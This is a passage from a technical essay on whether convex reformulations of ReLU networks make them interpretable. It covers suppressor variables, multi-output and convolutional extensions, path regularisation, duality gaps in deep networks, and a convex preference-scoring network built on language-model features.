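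A feature can also get a large weight without carrying any information about the quantity of interest. Suppose one sensor records the heart signal plus electrical interference, and a second sensor records only the interference. The best linear model subtracts the second reading from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The second sensor gets as much weight as the first, although its reading on its own contains no information about the heart. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

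In *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging* (2014), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues drew attention to this problem in brain imaging, where researchers were tempted to read a large weight as a sign of relevant brain activity at that location. Haufe and colleagues proposed converting the weights into a pattern that shows how each input varies with the model's output. For the two sensors, the pattern is proportional to (1, 0), which correctly locates the heart signal in the first sensor.

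The pattern shows where the information is, but one needs the weights to find out how the model will behave after a change. If somebody unplugs the second sensor, for example, the model's output will contain all the interference. One can predict this from the weights but not from the pattern.

ReLU switches make this harder, because they can create correlations. Suppose the heart signal and the interference are each +1 or −1 at random, independently of each other, and a neuron that reads the first sensor is on when their sum is at least zero. When the neuron is on and the interference is +1, the heart signal is equally likely to be +1 or −1. When the neuron is on and the interference is −1, the heart signal must be +1. The second sensor is therefore informative among the inputs that activate this neuron, even though it is uninformative over the whole dataset. Anyone who applies Haufe and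 colleagues' correction to the pieces or regions of a network would have to recalculate it for each one.

### Evidence from users

The ECG and image-reconstruction papers do not test whether the convex description helps a person understand the network. Ergen and Pilanci write that convex models are "more transparent and easier to understand", but their experiments measure optimisation and prediction.

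Experiments with ordinary linear models give some idea of what to expect. In experiments with 3,800 participants in total, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Some participants saw a model with two features and others saw one with eight, and the weights were either visible or hidden. The models were otherwise functionally identical.

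Participants who saw the weights of a two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who could see a model's weights were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

These results support the idea that a very short linear model is easier to simulate. They give less reason to hope that showing someone a network's linear pieces will help them decide when not to trust the network. Someone reading a network must also first work out which pieces are on and then add them up, which the participants did not have to do.

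A direct study could follow the same design. Each participant would see the same small network as a list of pieces, as the effective linear model for each input, or as a table of the original weights. They would then predict its outputs on new inputs and try to spot its errors. If the relabelling objection is right, people who see the pieces should do no better than people who see the table.

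## Does the reading extend to deeper and larger networks?

The networks discussed so far have one hidden layer and one output, but most networks in use have more of both. Pilanci and co-authors have extended the convex program in several ways, but most of these extensions make the linear pieces harder to read.

### Several outputs

A network that sorts photographs into ten classes has ten outputs. Each of its neurons computes a single number, (x·u)+, and multiplies it by a list v of output weights, one per output, so it contributes (x·u)+ v. Where the neuron is on, its coefficients form a matrix uvᵀ with one row per feature and one column per output. Every column is a multiple of u, so the matrix has rank one.

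Two neurons with the same pattern now merge only if their output weights point in the same direction. Sahiner, Ergen and colleagues (2020), in *Vector-output ReLU Neural Network Problems are Copositive Programs*, therefore give each pattern a matrix V_i, which is the sum of its neurons' matrices. They prove that training a wide enough network with weight decay is equivalent to

minimise ½‖D_1 X V_1 + … + D_P X V_P − Y‖² + β(N_1(V_1) + … + N_P(V_P))

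where Y has one column of labels per output. The penalty N_i(V_i) is the smallest total of ‖u‖‖v‖ over all ways to build V_i from neurons in the activation cone for pattern i. Without the cone condition, it would be the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Zeger and Pilanci describe this norm as a standard tool for finding low-rank matrices. It acts on singular values as the lasso acts on single weights, and sets the small ones to zero.

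Sahiner and colleagues call the result a "piecewise low-rank model". A low-rank piece can be described with fewer numbers. With 3,072 features and ten outputs, a full matrix has 30,720 coefficients, but a rank-one matrix needs only 3,082 numbers.

However, a matrix piece lacks something that a single-output piece has. Take the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), with labels (2, 1) and (1, 2). As β tends to zero, the optimal piece is the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and its penalty is 4. At least two different networks produce it:

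| Network | Neurons (input weights → output weights) | Total ‖u‖‖v‖ | Output at (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) → (1, ½) and (0, 1) → (0, 1½) | 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 | (0, 0) |
| B | (1, 0) → (1, 0), (0, 1) → (0, 1) and (1, 1) → (1, 1) | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 | (1, 0) |

With one output, a piece v_i is on wherever x·v_i is positive, so the vector itself determines where the piece is on. When there are several outputs, each piece is a matrix, and the matrix alone doesn't determine this because it doesn't determine the neurons. A list of matrices reproduces the network's outputs on the training points, but a reader needs the neurons to predict its outputs on other inputs.

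With several outputs, it also becomes harder to show that a missing piece would not have helped. The optimality test within a single pattern is a convex problem for one output, but Sahiner and colleagues describe it as NP-hard in general for several.

The optimal network stays simple in one case, when the data are whitened, there are no more examples than features, and the labels just mark each example's class. It then has one neuron per class, with input weights proportional to the sum of that class's training inputs. On 3,000 whitened CIFAR-10 images, this formula gave the same training loss as SGD. As with one output, though, a linear model would fit the training labels of such data just as well.

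### Filters on image patches

A convolutional network applies each of its filters to every patch of an image. Ergen and Pilanci (2020), in *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures*, derive an exact program for networks with one such layer that add up each filter's responses over all K patches. Each piece is a vector c the size of the filter. On the training images, it contributes

D_1 X_1 c + D_2 X_2 c + … + D_K X_K c

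where X_k contains the k-th patch of every image and D_k marks the images in which the filter is on at that patch.

These pieces can be easier to read than the effective linear model. Suppose the input is a signal of four numbers and the filter (−1, 1) applies to each pair of neighbouring numbers. It outputs the size of each rise and zero for each fall, so its total response is the sum of the rises.

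| Signal | Steps | Total response | Effective linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 1, 4) | 2, −1, 3 | 5 | (−1, 1, −1, 1) |
| (0, 2, 3, 4) | 2, 1, 1 | 4 | (−1, 0, 0, 1) |

"Add up the rises" describes both effective models, even though they look unrelated. With max pooling, which keeps only a filter's largest response, the outputs are 3 and 2, the steepest rise in each signal. The program then needs extra constraints to fix which patch has the largest response.

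Small filters also limit the number of patterns, because the rank in the earlier formula can't exceed the filter size. For 1,000 images of 28 × 28 pixels, a fully connected neuron can have about 10^301 patterns if the images have full rank, while a 3 × 3 filter can have at most about 2 × 10^42. Ergen and Pilanci point out that the limit for the filter grows only polynomially with the number of images, but 2 × 10^42 patterns are still too many to list.

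### Two levels of switches

A neuron in the second hidden layer receives the outputs of other neurons, each with its own switch. In *Path Regularization*, Ergen and Pilanci (2021) find an exact program for a three-layer network made of many small three-layer networks, or branches, side by side. The branches all receive the same input and share no weights, and the network adds their outputs.

The penalty also changes from weight decay to path regularisation. For each branch, path regularisation multiplies the weights along every path from input to output, adds up the squares of these products, and takes the square root.

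Suppose each branch has m neurons in its first layer and one in its second. A piece of the convex program is then a bundle of m vectors, which contributes

D_2 (D_11 X z_1 + D_12 X z_2 + … + D_1m X z_m)

to the predictions. The inner matrix D_1j marks the training points where first-layer neuron j is on, and the outer matrix D_2 marks those where the second-layer neuron is on. Linear constraints at both levels keep the vectors consistent with these patterns. The program adds the positive bundles, subtracts the negative ones, and charges β√(‖z_1‖² + … + ‖z_m‖²) for each.

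The branch ((x_1)+ − (x_2)+)+ shows how the levels interact. Its vectors are z_1 = (1, 0) and z_2 = (0, −1).

| Input | First-layer neurons that are on | Sum | Branch output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | both | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | both | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | first only | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 2), both inner neurons are on, but neither affects the output. If we delete z_2, the output rises from 0 to 1, because z_1 now contributes to it. In a shallow network, each vector contributes regardless of the others, but here one vector can determine whether another contributes, so a person can't read them one at a time.

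The penalty does not separate them either, because it can remove a whole branch but generally leaves all the vectors in a surviving branch nonzero. Ergen and Pilanci's CIFAR-10 experiment used 40 branches with 100 first-layer neurons each, so a single bundle has 307,200 coefficients.

Giving each branch m_2 second-layer neurons changes the program only by replacing β with β/√m_2. The recovered network has m_2 identical second-layer neurons in each branch, so the extra neurons weaken the penalty without creating new kinds of pieces.

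An earlier paper, *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2021), kept weight decay on the last two layers but had to limit the size of the first layer's weights. Its program also constrains each first-layer neuron separately. The branch in the table would violate those constraints, because −(x_2)+ is negative at (2, 1), where the second-layer neuron is on. *Path Regularization* constrains the sum instead, so first-layer neurons can make contributions of opposite signs. On 30 points arranged in spirals, the newer program recovered the pattern and the earlier one did not.

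### How fast the patterns multiply

Each first-layer neuron still has at most P_1 patterns. For any fixed choice of first-layer patterns and signs, the second-layer neuron acts like a neuron on a wider data matrix, [D_11 X, …, D_1m X]. The rank of this matrix can be as large as mr, so the earlier formula applies with mr in place of r. Each of the m first-layer neurons can also have any of P_1 patterns and either sign, which multiplies the count by (2P_1)^m.

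| Training data | Patterns in a shallow network | Combinations with m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points, rank 2 | 6 | up to 1,152 |
| 2,393 points, rank 3 | about 5.7 million | up to about 10^29 |

The second row uses the size of the ECG data. As the number of training points n increases, the bound grows like n^(2mr). *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* states n^(mr) in its summary of the result, but the exponent in the formula just before the summary is 2mr. Each additional layer multiplies the exponent by roughly the width of the layer below.

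In practice, Ergen and Pilanci sample a few combinations at random for image data. The problems with sampled patterns described earlier apply here too, and a sample covers a far smaller share of the possible combinations than before.

### The gap in ordinary deep networks

In an ordinary deep network, all the neurons in one layer share the layers below. Pilanci and Ergen's duality argument gives a lower bound on the training objective, and some shallow network always reaches that bound. *Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap* (Wang, Ergen and Pilanci, 2021) shows that ordinary networks with three layers may be unable to reach it.

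The proof uses networks without ReLUs. Suppose that a three-layer linear network must copy two input numbers to two outputs. The squared weights in its first layer must sum to 1, each second-layer neuron has input weights of length at most 1, and training minimizes the total length of the last layer's weight vectors. The first layer has to carry both inputs, so each gets a weight of only 1/√2. The last layer must then amplify both by √2, which gives a total length of 2.83, while the dual bound is 2.

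The gap closes only when the required map has rank one, according to Wang and colleagues' own formulas. A map with a single output always has rank one. Wang and colleagues state that the gap closes when the map's singular values are equal, but in this example both equal 1 and the gap remains.

Parallel branches remove the gap because each signal can have its own first layer. One branch copies the first number and another copies the second, each adding 1 to the objective, for a total of 2. The dual problem tests each candidate branch separately, always with a full-sized first layer, so its bound equals the objective value of the best parallel network. The gap is the amount that sharing a first layer adds to the objective.

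Wang and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero for parallel ReLU networks of any depth, given enough branches and a penalty that uses higher powers of the weights (cubes for three layers). The number of branches needed is at most the number of outputs times the number of training points, plus one. For ordinary three-layer ReLU networks, they settle only the case of rank-one data with a single output, where there is no gap. In general, the dual still describes a parallel network, so this approach gives no exact convex equivalent of an ordinary deep network, though another approach might.

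This matters for interpretation because sharing features between neurons is a large part of what distinguishes deep networks. If an early layer detects edges, many later neurons can use its output. A parallel description would give each branch its own edge detectors and hide the fact that the original network has only one set.

*Path Regularization* describes ordinary networks and ResNets (deep networks with shortcuts between layers) as special cases of the parallel design in which different branches use the same weights. But the convex program does not require branches to share weights, so its solution need not be an ordinary network or a ResNet. The exact results therefore cover networks redesigned to make them hold, which qualifies Zeger and Pilanci's statement that hidden convexity extends to "other deeper or varied architectures."

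### Convexity in the last layers

A more modest result carries over to ordinary deep ReLU networks. If all the earlier layers are held fixed, the last two layers of weights form a shallow ReLU network whose inputs are the features computed by those earlier layers. When the full network has one output and has reached a stationary point under weight decay, the stationary-point theorem applies to this shallow network. Its pieces are therefore optimal for their own patterns, given those features.

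The theorem doesn't explain the features. They also keep changing during training, so there is no fixed list of patterns until training ends.

Stacking has the same limitation. In *Path Regularization*, Ergen and Pilanci train a sequence of convex three-layer networks, each on the output of the previous one. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from less than 60% with one stage to almost 85% with five. Training each stage is a convex problem, but only the first stage's linear models act directly on pixels.

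### A convex network on top of a language model

The largest systems in this line of work use convexity in the same place. In *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, Feng and Pilanci (2026) aim to train language models to give the answers people prefer. Their method, COALA, leaves the language model's weights unchanged. It trains a shallow ReLU network on the model's internal features for a prompt and a reply to score how well people would like the reply.

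COALA trains in two phases, both convex. The first solves the convex program with a sample of activation patterns. The second fixes the input weights of the resulting neurons and adjusts only their output weights, by logistic regression on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Neither problem includes the language model, which can have billions of weights, as Llama-3.1-8B does. Feng and Pilanci state that COALA does not optimise the full model.

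The second phase also weakens the link with the convex theory. After the first phase, one could use the optimality test to explain why a certain piece is missing. The second phase changes the output weights to suit a different loss, so the final pieces need not be optimal for the program that selected them. Feng and Pilanci also rely on Kim and Pilanci's guarantee for the sampling, which assumes random Gaussian inputs, but a language model's features are not distributed that way.

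Even a perfect reading of the scoring network would leave most of the system unexplained. If the feature vector has 4,096 entries, each piece has 4,096 coefficients, and a coefficient of 0.3 on feature 217 means little until somebody finds out what that feature represents. The score also concerns which of two replies people prefer, so it does not explain how the language model came to write either one.

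Feng and Pilanci call COALA "more interpretable", but they seem to mean the training method, since they also write of "interpretable convergence guarantees". Their main results are that COALA needed as little as 17.6% of the computation of DPO, a standard method that adjusts the language model itself, and performed competitively on several benchmarks.

The pieces would be more useful if the features had reliable descriptions, because the scoring network would then show exactly how each feature affects the score. These descriptions are still incomplete because researchers have struggled to fully explain a large model's mechanisms.
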